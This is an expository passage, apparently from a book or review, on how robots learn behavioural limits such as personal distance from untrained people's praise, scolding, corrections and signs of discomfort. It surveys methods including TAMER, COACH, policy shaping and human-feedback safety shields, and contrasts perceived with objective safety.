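One problem was timing, because Nexi's body took a moment to follow when its program switched to a new action. Suppose the program switches from moving forward to turning right, but the robot keeps rolling forward for half a second. The trainer dislikes the end of the roll and presses the −1 button 0.4 seconds after it, which is 0.9 seconds after the switch. The credit window covers the time from 0.1 to 0.7 seconds after the switch, so the program assigns the whole −1 to the turn instead of the roll. The remedy was to make every action last long enough for the trainer to see it clearly and respond, which is why a turn took 2.5 seconds.

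The other source of confusion, and the most common reason for failure, was that the program lost track of the object. When the object left the cameras' range, the program kept using its last known position. For example, the trainer might carry the object behind Nexi and punish the robot for driving forward, away from it. The program would then record a punishment for moving forward while the object was two metres ahead, which the trainer may have wanted to encourage. Each press made the model worse, even though the trainer's judgment was sound.

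UT Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists the sessions in order. After "go to" succeeded, "magnetic control" failed three times in a row. Knox and colleagues then added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object, and the four remaining behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions.

Knox had spent years developing TAMER, yet he repeatedly failed to notice that the robot had lost track of the object, and a lay user is unlikely to do better. An alarm works only if the system can detect that it has lost track. A home robot that mistakes a coat stand for the grandmother would not sound one, and her family would go on praising and scolding it for its behaviour towards the coat stand.

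Showing the trainer only what the robot senses might help. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people steered a robot while watching a full video feed and others saw only what the robot perceived. The second group performed the task worse, but the robot learned more from their examples.

### One trainer and a freeze button

MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* presents the system as a way for "ordinary, non-technical users" to train a humanoid. No such user took part in the 2013 experiment, since Knox was the only trainer. The evidence for lay users comes from simulations in 2009, in which nine people trained a program to play *Tetris* and nineteen trained one to drive a car up a hill. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. In the car task, the four without a computer science background did as well as the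 other fifteen or slightly better, which suggests that pressing the buttons takes no technical skill. But a simulated car does exactly what the screen shows, so these trainers never faced the mismatches that ruined Knox's sessions. They also worked towards a score that the researchers had set, not a limit of their own. Later research also found that people's feedback depends on how well the learner is currently doing.

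A separate button on the remote, not the learned behaviour, kept the training safe. It froze Nexi on the spot to prevent collisions with things in the room. It also switched learning off, so pressing it taught the robot nothing about what had been dangerous, although other systems do learn from being stopped. Keeping safety separate from learning was sensible with a half-trained policy, but it means the experiment provides no evidence that two buttons can teach a robot to avoid collisions.

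A more recent experiment made the same division. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates next to a humanoid robot in virtual reality and judge, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether it kept enough distance. A built-in stop halted the robot whenever it came within one metre of anyone. Some participants could give feedback whenever they liked, as Knox had done, while the others answered a prompt after every third crate. Prompted participants gave more ratings, 9.2 on average against 5.2, but 93% of their ratings were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. Unprompted ratings matched how safe people later said they had felt much better than prompted ones did.

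This supports Knox's free-form approach, since someone who feels crowded can object at once instead of waiting to be asked. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have made people more generous. Some may also have answered that the distance was sufficient because the robot had a built-in stop and never hit anyone. Coroiu and colleagues recruited the participants from within their own research institute. Ordinary navigation software steered the robot throughout, so it did not learn from the participants' feedback.

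## How untrained people give reward and punishment

Knox had designed the program he was training, so he knew that each button press counted as a judgement of what Nexi had just done. Someone without that knowledge may press the same button to encourage the robot or to warn it about its next move. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people use a reward signal when nobody has taught them how the learner works.

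### Sophie's Kitchen

The experiment used a computer game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, had to learn to bake a cake. Sophie stood between a shelf, a table and an oven, and had flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It could turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, counted as disasters, which brought an automatic reward of −1 and restarted the attempt.

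Sophie's program used *Q-learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning. For every state s and action a it stores a score, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. After each action it corrects the score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available in the next state. The learning rate α, which was 0.3 in this game, sets how far one experience moves the score. The discount factor γ was 0.75.

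The 18 participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. They could click on an object first to show that the reward was about that object. The program still treated every reward as feedback on the whole situation, but the clicks showed the researchers what people meant to reward or punish. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they liked, then were paid $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake it could bake alone. All but one succeeded. They weren't typical householders, since they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, though the ratings varied widely.

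The researchers had told the 18 participants that they could only give feedback, not instructions, but many used rewards as instructions anyway. Eight participants aimed fewer than half of their object rewards at the object Sophie had last used. The clearest cases were rewards for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which 15 participants gave at least once. Leaving it there achieved nothing, so the reward can only have meant "take this next".

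In interviews, people said they used feedback to mark objects they did or did not want Sophie to use next. Marking an unwanted object matters for behavioural limits because it is a warning. If a household robot turns towards the stove and its owner scolds it before it touches anything, Q-learning lowers the score for turning. The score for touching the stove does not change, so a robot that arrives from the other side of the kitchen has not learned to avoid touching it.

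Participants also showed the usual bias towards praise. On average 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have felt bad about punishing Sophie or thought that it needed encouragement. Punishment may also have seemed useless, because a Q-learning program shows no reaction to it until the program returns to the same state, which can take a long time. A participant could easily conclude that Sophie was ignoring the punishment.

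A robot's looks may add to people's bias toward positive feedback. Eggers and colleagues had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm picking up a soft toy, half of which showed clear failures. When the robot's screen showed a plain face, people gave 1.71 positive judgments for each negative one. With larger eyes set lower on the face, the ratio was 2.65. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.061), so it is only suggestive. Such an effect would matter for home robots because their makers tend to choose friendly faces, and teaching a prohibition depends on people being willing to disapprove.

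Eggers and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the program randomly turns some praise into punishment if a person keeps praising bad actions. It recognises bad actions by comparing the praise with a reward that a programmer has defined. A family's own rule has no such reward, so the program could not distinguish undeserved praise from praise by a household that doesn't mind the action.

The third finding was that participants gave rewards more often over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected them to tire of giving feedback. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action. Several said they gave more once they saw that it helped. They also stopped giving object rewards after noticing that these had no special effect. Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, so people gave less feedback when it was most useful. An owner who sees no response to the first few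 scoldings may likewise give up before the robot has learned the limit.

### Changing the learner to suit the teacher

Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, responded by changing the program instead of training the people. They added a separate channel for guidance. Sophie now waited briefly before each action, and right-clicking an object made Sophie choose among the actions that involved it. Rewards still updated the scores. Another channel let people send encouragement, and the researchers later found that this made people less likely to use the reward signal to encourage Sophie.

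The second change made Sophie look at the object of each candidate action for one second before acting, so a long series of looks showed that the program had no clear choice. The third made Sophie immediately reverse an action that someone disapproved of, if it had a natural opposite, for example by putting down what it had just picked up.

Thomaz's 2006 thesis, also titled *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, describes follow-up studies of the modified game with about 200 people. Guidance improved learning both when an expert trained 20 simulated robots by a strict procedure and when ordinary players trained them. Sophie's gaze led people to give more guidance when the program had many options and less when it had few, which matched its need for help. Learning also became more efficient and robust when the program reversed actions that people had punished.

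Immediate reversal is appealing in a home robot because it shows the owner that the robot has registered the feedback, which Sophie's original program never did. A robot scolded for entering the bedroom, for example, would back out. But some actions, such as cooking eggs, can't be undone, and reversal can be the wrong response even when it is possible. A robot that has just turned away from the grandmother should not turn back towards her because somebody disliked the noise.

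### Feedback depends on how well the learner is doing

Even with separate channels, Sophie's program assumed that a given action in a given situation always deserves the same reward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with online workers who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones, so the green squares were a simple behavioural limit. After each step, the trainers rated the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

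The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so it learned nothing. The first two runs differed between trainers, but on the third every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green squares and wasted time. Trainers who had watched the dog walk straight through the green squares twice gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8. Those who had already seen the detour twice gave the same step an average of −18.3, and those who had seen the best route twice gave it −10.8.

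People punished a dog for taking a path that stayed within the limit, because they had come to expect a path at least that good. A program that treats feedback as a fixed reward would learn that the detour is bad. It would get no further feedback showing that the green squares are worse, since the dog no longer walks through them.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

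A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the total expected if the learner follows its current policy. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always trespasses and −4 for one that always takes the best route. The trainers' feedback didn't match the advantage perfectly. When a dog always took the detour, the advantage of taking it again was zero, yet the trainers punished it. They seem to have objected to the lack of progress.

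Their learning method, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), applies the feedback directly to the policy:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, f is the person's feedback, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action the robot took. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which θ must change to make that action more likely. Dividing by the probability compensates for the fact that common actions collect feedback more often.

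Consider a robot half a metre from the grandmother that can either stop or move forward, with one number θ expressing its preference for stopping. If the probability of stopping is 1 / (1 + e^−θ), the fraction in the formula works out at 1 minus that probability. With α = 1 and θ = 0, the robot at first stops half the time. It stops, and the owner reacts:

- Praise (f = +1): θ rises from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of stopping from 50% to 62%.
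- Silence (f = 0): θ stays at 0, and the probability stays at 50%.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, each in less than two minutes. In one, it approached the ball when far away and backed away when close. The trainer was one of the researchers, and the team had built the image processing around the colours of these two objects, so the training times are weak evidence of how quickly a family could teach a robot to recognise and avoid a person.

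The controller's strongest button, +4, also reinforced much older actions than +1 did. COACH applies feedback to past actions through a record that fades over time. The record lost half its strength in about half a second for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes for +4. This let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once, but it could also reinforce unwanted actions within the sequence. In a home, a +4 for delivering a cup of tea would also strengthen whatever the robot did on the way, including brushing past the grandmother two minutes earlier. A −1 given at the end would do little to discourage that contact.

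### When the scolding stops

A satisfied owner tends to go quiet. What this does to a limit depends on how the program treats silence.

Suppose scolding has lowered the robot's score for moving too close to the grandmother to −1. Its program uses Q-learning with Sophie's learning rate of 0.3 and, for simplicity, a discount factor of zero. The robot now keeps its distance, so the owner stops watching. But like most Q-learning programs, the program still occasionally tries a random action. Each time the robot moves too close without being scolded, the program records a reward of 0, and the score moves 30% closer to zero, to −0.7, then −0.49, then −0.34. After five such moves the score is −0.17, and a small bonus for a faster route could outweigh it.

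With COACH, f = 0 when the owner gives no feedback, so the policy does not change and the robot keeps any limit it has learned. Half-learned limits also stay as they are. If the owner stops giving feedback when the robot keeps its distance 62% of the time, the robot will continue to come too close the other 38%.

TAMER, the method that trained Nexi, can also fail because it learns from the exact size of each reward. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train the TurtleBot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first rewarded staying with many quick presses, which added up to a large reward. When they later showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward.

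If staying had earned +5 and moving forward +3, a single +1 for staying made TAMER lower its estimate of staying towards 1. Once that estimate fell below 3, moving forward looked better. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The difference matters if the ball is a person whom the robot must not approach. Once the lesson seems finished, an owner would say a brief "good" when the robot keeps still, and with TAMER that can undo the lesson.

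### Late, missing and mistaken feedback

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested how well a robot learns from a teacher who responds late, gives feedback irregularly and eventually leaves. They used simulated teachers to vary one weakness at a time. In a maze of 64 squares, the teacher sent +1 when the robot moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In the tests with delays, 30% of the teacher's responses arrived at once, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late.

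The simplest method adds the person's feedback to the programmed reward. Without delays, it learned faster than a program with no teacher, but these short delays were enough to remove that advantage. Less frequent feedback slowed every method, especially Deep TAMER, which relies only on the teacher.

Arakawa and colleagues got better results by training two models and keeping them apart. One, Q, estimates the future reward from the task. The other, H, predicts the person's feedback, as TAMER does. The robot takes the action with the highest value of

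α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

where the two weights set how much each model counts. This combination coped best with rare and delayed feedback. In a demonstration, a small robot car learned its way through a physical maze while a camera read a person's face, counting a happy expression as +1 and anger, disgust or sadness, among others, as −1. The program confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time, and the car still learned.

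Misread reactions matter less in a maze, though, because reaching the goal brings a separate reward that gradually corrects the resulting mistakes. A robot learning a limit such as "don't crowd her" gets no such reward to correct its mistakes.

People who teach robots sometimes give wrong feedback. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) describes a classroom study in which 58 children aged eight and nine, at an English-speaking primary school in the UK, taught French to a small humanoid robot. The robot picked an answer on a tablet, and the child pressed a button to mark it right or wrong. On average, the children's judgments were correct 89% of the time in a vocabulary game and 74% of the time in a grammar game, where they had to apply a rule about masculine, feminine and plural words. Results in the grammar game varied so much between children (the standard deviation was 29 percentage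 points) that some were probably close to guessing.

*Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) describes the simplified version of TAMER that the robot used to learn. The method keeps a score for each answer to each question and moves it towards the child's latest feedback, +1 or −1. If a child recognises a wrong answer 74% of the time, the average feedback for that answer is −0.74 + 0.26 = −0.48. The score still tends to end up negative, but the average feedback is only about half as strong as it would be if the child were always right. A child who is right less than half the time teaches the robot the opposite of the rule.

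These children had had a lesson on the material two days earlier and could press a help button to look up the answer. A child teaching a robot at home has no such button to check whether it may enter the home office. The classroom robot also prompted any child who hadn't responded after ten seconds, which reduces missing feedback. But Coroiu and colleagues found that unprompted feedback may be more reliable for judgments of comfort.

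### When nobody is watching

Arakawa and colleagues also made their simulated teacher leave permanently after 30 attempts. Deep TAMER stopped improving, while the combined method kept improving with the help of the task reward. The combined method reduces the weight on human feedback, α_h, by 0.01% at every step. The weight halves after about 6,900 steps and falls to 1% of its starting value after about 46,000, which is less than 13 hours at one decision per second.

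This design makes sense when the person is only helping the robot find a goal that the task reward already describes, but it is wrong for teaching a limit. If the task rewards speed and only the owner objects to the short route through the hallway, the objection will eventually stop affecting the robot's behaviour, however clearly the owner expressed it.

Even a person who is present and paying attention can leave mistakes uncorrected. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm to a better position whenever they thought it was going wrong. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a script. The arm was heading for success in 75% of the 64 trials for half the participants, and in only 25%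 for the other half.

People failed to correct 2.8% of the better robot's mistakes, compared with 11.3% of the worse robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and let more of its mistakes pass. People also interfered needlessly with 9.8% of the better robot's successful moves, compared with 2.0% of the worse robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. Some movements were *legible*, meaning that the arm exaggerated its path to reveal its target early. These movements did not make people's corrections significantly more accurate, whereas Sophie's gaze had improved people's guidance.

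Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. By these error rates, that is a bad assumption for a robot that is still learning, because people let the most failures pass at the stage when they most need to teach it its limits. The worse robot was heading for failure in 48 of 64 trials, so about a quarter of the moves that people let pass would have been failures, compared with about 1% for the better robot. (Wang and colleagues give this share as 4.1% and 7.1%, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures.)

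A safer approach is to let an unsupervised robot do only what somebody has approved. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz built a program that behaves differently depending on whether a person is watching (*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*). Their motivating example is a robot learning to put away cups. It can try new methods while a person is present, but when alone it should use a slower method already known to be acceptable, because experimenting may break glass.

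The program extends *policy shaping*, which treats feedback as evidence about whether an action is right. It assumes that each judgment is correct with probability C, here 0.9. If δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is good is

C^δ / ( C^δ + (1 − C)^δ )

With no feedback, this is 50%. One scolding lowers it to 10%, two to 1.2% and three to 0.14%. Silence leaves δ unchanged, so the limit doesn't fade when the owner stops commenting.

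The program then multiplies this probability by the preference it has learned from the task reward, so the reward can sometimes outweigh a limit. If the robot would take a forbidden step 90% of the time based on the task reward alone, and the only alternative has had no feedback, one scolding reduces this to 64%, two to 18% and three to about 2%.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also took the person's attention into account. While someone watches, the robot chooses actions that the person hasn't yet seen half the time and approved actions the other half. When nobody watches, it chooses only among actions with more approvals than disapprovals, if there are any.

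In simulation, the robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off. The program's caution helped more when the simulated teacher watched less. Over 100 attempts, the program collected 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping when the teacher watched only two sessions of ten attempts each, 26% more when the teacher watched half the time, and 6% more when the teacher watched throughout.

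The evidence from real people is weaker. Fourteen members of a university community taught a real robot arm the same task, spending part of the session behind a curtain that hid it, and the researchers could use data from ten of them. The cautious program did slightly better over the 20 attempts in the laboratory, but chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued each person's training in simulation, the difference was larger but still not significant (p = 0.085).

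The researchers also told the program when somebody was watching. A home robot would have to work this out from its cameras, and a person on the sofa may be looking at a phone instead of the robot. A more serious gap is that where nobody has approved any action, the program goes back to ordinary policy shaping and may try any available action. A robot that enters a room alone for the first time would be in that position, and the safer rule would be to stand still or go back the way it came.

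## Personal distance learned from signs of discomfort

People who feel crowded by a robot may step back or look away without meaning to teach it anything. A robot could learn from this implicit feedback without anyone pressing a button. Gunes and Churamani (2023), in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, add that people are less conscious of giving these signals than of giving deliberate praise or scolding, and so are less likely to tire of it. But the robot has to guess why a person stepped back or looked away.

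When two people talk, they adjust their distance and eye contact to avoid discomfort, mostly without noticing. In *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues used reinforcement learning to have a humanoid robot do something similar. The robot responded to signs of discomfort by adjusting how far away it stood, how often it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements.

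### Trying a little closer and a little further away

The policy here consists of a few settings, such as a distance in centimetres. The robot does not store a score for every situation and action, as Sophie's program did. It uses *policy-gradient* reinforcement learning, which changes the settings directly in whichever direction raises the reward. A common version of the method repeats three steps:

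1. **Try small variations.** If the current distance is 80 centimetres, the robot stands at 70, 80 or 90 centimetres in different interactions. It varies its gaze, speed and timing slightly at the same time.
2. **Compare the rewards.** The program sorts the interactions by distance and averages the reward for each. The other settings vary at random, so their effects roughly cancel out. It then does the same for gaze, speed and timing.
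3. **Move the settings.** If 90 centimetres earned more than 70, the distance increases a little. If 80 did best, it stays the same. The next round starts from the new settings.

Varying all the settings at once saves time. Four settings with three values each have 81 combinations, but twelve interactions are enough to try each value about four times.

Mitsunaga and colleagues computed the reward from how much the person moved and how much they looked at the robot's face. Moving counted as a sign of discomfort, and looking at the face as a sign of ease. A reward of this kind has the form

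R = b × g − a × m

where m is how far the person moved during the interaction, g is the share of the time they spent looking at the robot's face, and a and b are weights that the designer chooses. With 2 points per centimetre for a and 500 points for b, one round might look like this:

| Robot's distance | Person's movement | Time looking at its face | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cm | 60 cm | 60% | 300 − 120 = 180 |
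| 80 cm | 40 cm | 70% | 350 − 80 = 270 |
| 90 cm | 20 cm | 80% | 400 − 40 = 360 |

The reward rises with distance, so the robot moves its setting outwards.

Twelve people took part, and Mitsunaga and colleagues concluded that the robot could adapt to individual preferences on its own. They had first reported the work as an experiment in 2005, in *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. The 2008 article calls it a pilot study, which seems the better name, because a test with twelve people can show that the method can work but not how often it would fail in ordinary homes.

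The robot learns a preference this way rather than a behavioural limit. The search settles at the distance with the highest reward, but the robot keeps testing distances 10 centimetres closer as long as learning continues. Discomfort also counts only as a penalty, which rewards can offset. In the example, the robot loses 100 points when a person steps back half a metre, but regains them all if the person also looks at its face for an extra 20% of the time.

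### Someone who cannot step back

People also look at things that worry them. Suppose the robot stops 40 centimetres from a grandmother in her armchair. She can't step back, and she watches its face the whole time because she doesn't trust it. Her movement is zero and her gaze is 100%, so the robot earns 500 points, more than at any distance in the table. It would learn to crowd her because she is alarmed and can't move away.

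The opposite mistake, seeing discomfort where there is none, is less dangerous. She may shift in her seat because her hip hurts, or walk off because the kettle is boiling, and the robot would count this against the distance it was testing. These errors tend to average out over many interactions, but the error caused by the armchair does not, because she sits in it every evening.

More sensors help only if they measure the signs people actually show. Gunes and Churamani describe an experiment in which 30 people played a memory game on a desktop computer and in virtual reality. A chest sensor recorded their heart activity, and an armband recorded muscle activity in the arm they played with. At the hardest level, the players showed clear strain in the other hand, which lay in their lap without a sensor. The researchers tried several learning methods on the recordings, but none recognised the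 players' emotional state well. Gunes and Churamani conclude that researchers should study how people show a feeling before deciding how to measure it. A robot that tracks only gaze and movement, for example, would miss the discomfort of a person gripping an armrest.

### A robot waiter that reads faces or listens

*Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* (McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes, 2022) compares implicit and deliberate feedback for teaching a humanoid robot waiter how to approach customers and where to stand. The robot's reward came either from an estimate of the customer's emotional state, based on their face, or from what the customer said.

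The researchers first ran an online survey in which people labelled approach behaviours, then used this dataset to pre-train the robot waiter's reinforcement learning agent. This meant the robot didn't have to begin by trying behaviours at random on customers. It started with roughly the average opinion on how close a waiter should come, though that could still be wrong for a particular customer.

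Twenty-one people then tried every version of the robot, with four tasks for each:

| Version | What changed its behaviour during the session |
|---|---|
| Random control | Nothing |
| Pre-trained | Nothing |
| Spoken feedback | The customer's verbal responses |
| Facial feedback | The customer's estimated emotional state |

According to the study's supplement, the researchers recorded both kinds of feedback in every version but used each to update the robot in only one.

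Participants rated both adaptive versions as more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and their positioning as more appropriate. This is good evidence that a crowd's opinion is only a starting point, since a few minutes of individual feedback improved on it. Of the two adaptive versions, participants preferred the one that responded to speech, and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. Gunes and Churamani infer that for a task like a waiter's, the robot needs explicit feedback about the task as well as the ability to read emotions.

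That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on a rating of how well the robot adapted to what people said, and a robot that ignores speech can hardly score well on that. The ratings also record impressions, which can be mistaken. AIBO's trainers in Tokyo were similarly convinced that the robot understood them, although its behaviour had been programmed in advance. The ratings of positioning bear more directly on distance, and on those both kinds of feedback scored higher than no feedback.

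A robot in a home can also misread faces. Gunes and Churamani explain that most programs for reading expressions learn from still images collected from the internet, cropped to the face and labelled with one of six basic emotions. When they applied such programs to people doing office-like tasks, the programs labelled concentration as "surprise" or as a negative feeling. The training images also show mainly young and middle-aged adults, and the programs are less accurate for children and older people. The grandmother is therefore among the people whose discomfort a robot is most likely to misread.

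Even a correctly read smile may have nothing to do with the robot's distance. If a customer smiles because her drink has arrived, the smile still rewards the robot waiter for standing where it is. A spoken complaint such as "you're too close" at least identifies which setting to change.

McQuillin and colleagues did not test a robot that used both signals. Maroto-Gómez and Malfaz combined explicit and implicit feedback in a social robot that learned which activities its users liked. The combination matched users' preferences better than either signal alone. But the implicit signal came from how people used each activity, so the result provides little evidence about facial expressions or personal space.

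### A shield that people adjust

In both experiments, the person's reactions served as a reward. Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) instead used feedback to set a constraint in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built a *shield*, a safety filter that removes certain actions from the robot's choices. For a mobile robot moving among people, the shield enforced a minimum distance, and human feedback determined that distance.

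Marta and colleagues chose this approach because shields with mathematical guarantees tend to be too restrictive. These shields usually assume that everything around the robot may behave like an adversary. A robot that had to allow for someone deliberately stepping into its path at any moment would barely be able to use a hallway. The team aimed for *perceived safety*, meaning behaviour that people experience as safe and that is as cautious as those people want.

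*Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022), a lecture on the method, describes two loops. In the inner loop, the robot learns its task by reinforcement learning but can choose only actions the shield allows. In the outer loop, people see examples of the resulting behaviour and rate them on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". The program then adjusts the shield, retrains the robot and shows new examples, until further ratings barely change the shield.

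Unlike a step back, a rating is explicit feedback, but both reflect how comfortable the person feels. The program converts each rating into an estimate of the right minimum distance. For example, if the current minimum is 1 metre, "very unsafe" might add 25 centimetres, "fine" might add nothing and "very safe" might subtract 25 centimetres. If two people answer "very unsafe" and one answers "fine", the average estimate is about 1.17 metres.

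The program does not jump straight to this value, because three people may be unrepresentative. It treats the right distance as uncertain and describes it with a bell curve, whose mean μ is the best estimate and whose variance s² measures the doubt. It describes the ratings with a second bell curve of variance σ² and draws n sample values from it, with average x̄. Bayes' rule then gives a new estimate:

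new s² = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/s²)

new μ = new s² × (μ/s² + n x̄/σ²)

The second line is an average of the old estimate and the new evidence, with more weight on whichever is more certain. With s = σ = 20 centimetres, n = 3 and x̄ = 1.17 metres, the old estimate has the same weight as one sample. The new distance is (1.00 + 3 × 1.17) / 4, or about 1.13 metres, and s falls to 10 centimetres.

Pek shows how this works in a simulated Moon landing, where running the main engine above 85% of its power counted as unsafe. Simulated people gave the ratings. The shield learned the right engine limit even when half of the feedback was random, but it needed more training. Marta and colleagues ran two user studies with real participants for the robot moving among people, and report that the method produced policies people perceived as safe.

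The Moon landing shows that the method copes with random errors, which cancel out. It can't correct an error that everyone shares, such as a belief that the robot brakes faster than it does. Averaging can also erase a real difference between people. If a grandson answers "very safe" and his grandmother "very unsafe", their guesses of 75 centimetres and 1.25 metres average to 1 metre, and the shield stays where it was.

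The scale could mislead a lay user. Only "fine" leaves the shield unchanged, while "very unsafe" and "very safe" change it by the same amount in opposite directions. A person who rates the robot "very safe" for keeping a generous distance is therefore allowing it to come closer next time. Someone used to rating taxi drivers would probably expect the highest rating to mean that the robot should keep behaving the same way.

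The same ratings also move the shield less with each round, because the program's uncertainty keeps shrinking. After ten rounds like the one above, unanimous ratings of "very unsafe" would add only about 2 centimetres. This is sensible if opinions are stable, but if the grandmother has started using a walking frame and needs more room, someone has to raise the program's uncertainty again.

Pek describes a shield, built from a simple correction, for limits that have no adjustable size. A simulated coffee delivery robot kept getting stuck after carpets were added. A person without expertise suggested that it should never move onto a carpet, and the shield blocked every such move. The robot then succeeded, which it never did without the shield. Pek cautions that incorrect feedback may produce a solution that doesn't work in other situations.

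In his doctoral thesis, *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Marta (2025) argues that a single reward cannot capture most human goals. He also warns that asking people for feedback burdens them and can spoil the interaction.

### Feeling safe and being safe

All of this work assumes that a robot people are comfortable with will not hurt them. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in a survey of the research, describe perceived safety as a person's impression of how dangerous a robot is, together with their level of comfort. Neither depends on how well the robot's brakes work. Linard, in *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, contrasts perceived safety with objective safety, which concerns what actually happens, such as how many accidents occur with and without a new sensor.

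A distance that feels comfortable in a hallway can still be unsafe. Suppose the family is comfortable with a minimum distance of 60 centimetres. A robot that drives at one metre per second and needs half a metre to stop will start braking 1.1 metres from the grandmother. If she stands still, it stops 60 centimetres away. If she walks towards it at one metre per second just as it begins to brake, they collide after about two thirds of a second, while the robot is still moving at a third of its original speed. The family could rate the robot sincerely and consistently without revealing this risk, because on most days she stands still.

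A learned comfort distance therefore records what people have tolerated so far. Linard warns of *overtrust*, in which people rely on a system more than its abilities justify. Each uneventful trip can make a family more relaxed, and if the robot responds to their calm by coming closer, it uses up the margin that kept the earlier trips uneventful. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, simply because the program follows its reward or ratings.

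Avoiding discomfort can also lead a robot away from the safer action. In the pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), a navigation system for residential buildings, ten people met a delivery robot in a straight corridor while a hidden operator controlled it. In one movement pattern the robot stopped at a certain distance from the person, and in another it started in the middle of the corridor and moved to the side. Participants generally rated stopping lowest, even though a robot that stands still can't run into anyone. They also felt less safe when the robot swerved abruptly 2 or 4 metres away from them, and the developers eventually had it start moving aside at 8 metres.

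A program that learned only from such ratings would learn to avoid stopping. The participants' preference was reasonable, since a robot that halts in front of someone in a corridor is in the way. But they were judging how pleasant the encounter was, and the rating doesn't separate this from how dangerous it was. Results from ten people in one corridor can't establish a general rule, but they do show that people's comfort doesn't always match their safety.

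Distance preferences also depend on factors unrelated to the risk of injury. Linard describes a common rule of thumb that a robot should keep the same distance from people as they keep from it. He adds that this distance varies with the task and with whether the robot looks like a person, an animal or a machine. Changing a 60-kilogram robot's appearance could therefore bring it closer to the grandmother even though its weight stayed the same. Linard also notes that survey responses do not always match behaviour, so someone may say she feels safe and still step back. For a protective limit, the robot should follow whichever signal indicates that she wants more room.

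These difficulties suggest keeping two distances. Engineers calculate one from the robot's speed, its brakes and how fast a person might move, and the robot learns the other from the family's reactions. It always keeps to the larger of the two, so a misread smile or an overconfident grandson can at worst bring it back to the calculated minimum. This also makes the armchair problem less serious. The robot may still learn to stand closer than the grandmother likes, but not so close that it could hit her.

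*Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, by Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, separates two requirements for shared workplaces, that every possible situation be provably safe and that the human also feel safe. The built-in stop on the virtual robot that Coroiu and colleagues tested served the same purpose.

The two layers can still interfere with each other. According to *But where are you going*, a study of mobile robots in industry, a triggered safety system typically causes an emergency stop, which overrides the considerate movement the designers had tuned. Developers may therefore have to add further limits that keep the robot from triggering it by accident. In the hallway, the robot would have to slow down or move aside well before it reached the calculated distance. Otherwise the grandmother would mostly experience sudden stops, and the robot would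 learn from her discomfort with those stops instead of learning what distance she prefers.

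## Stopping or vetoing the robot: learning what is dangerous

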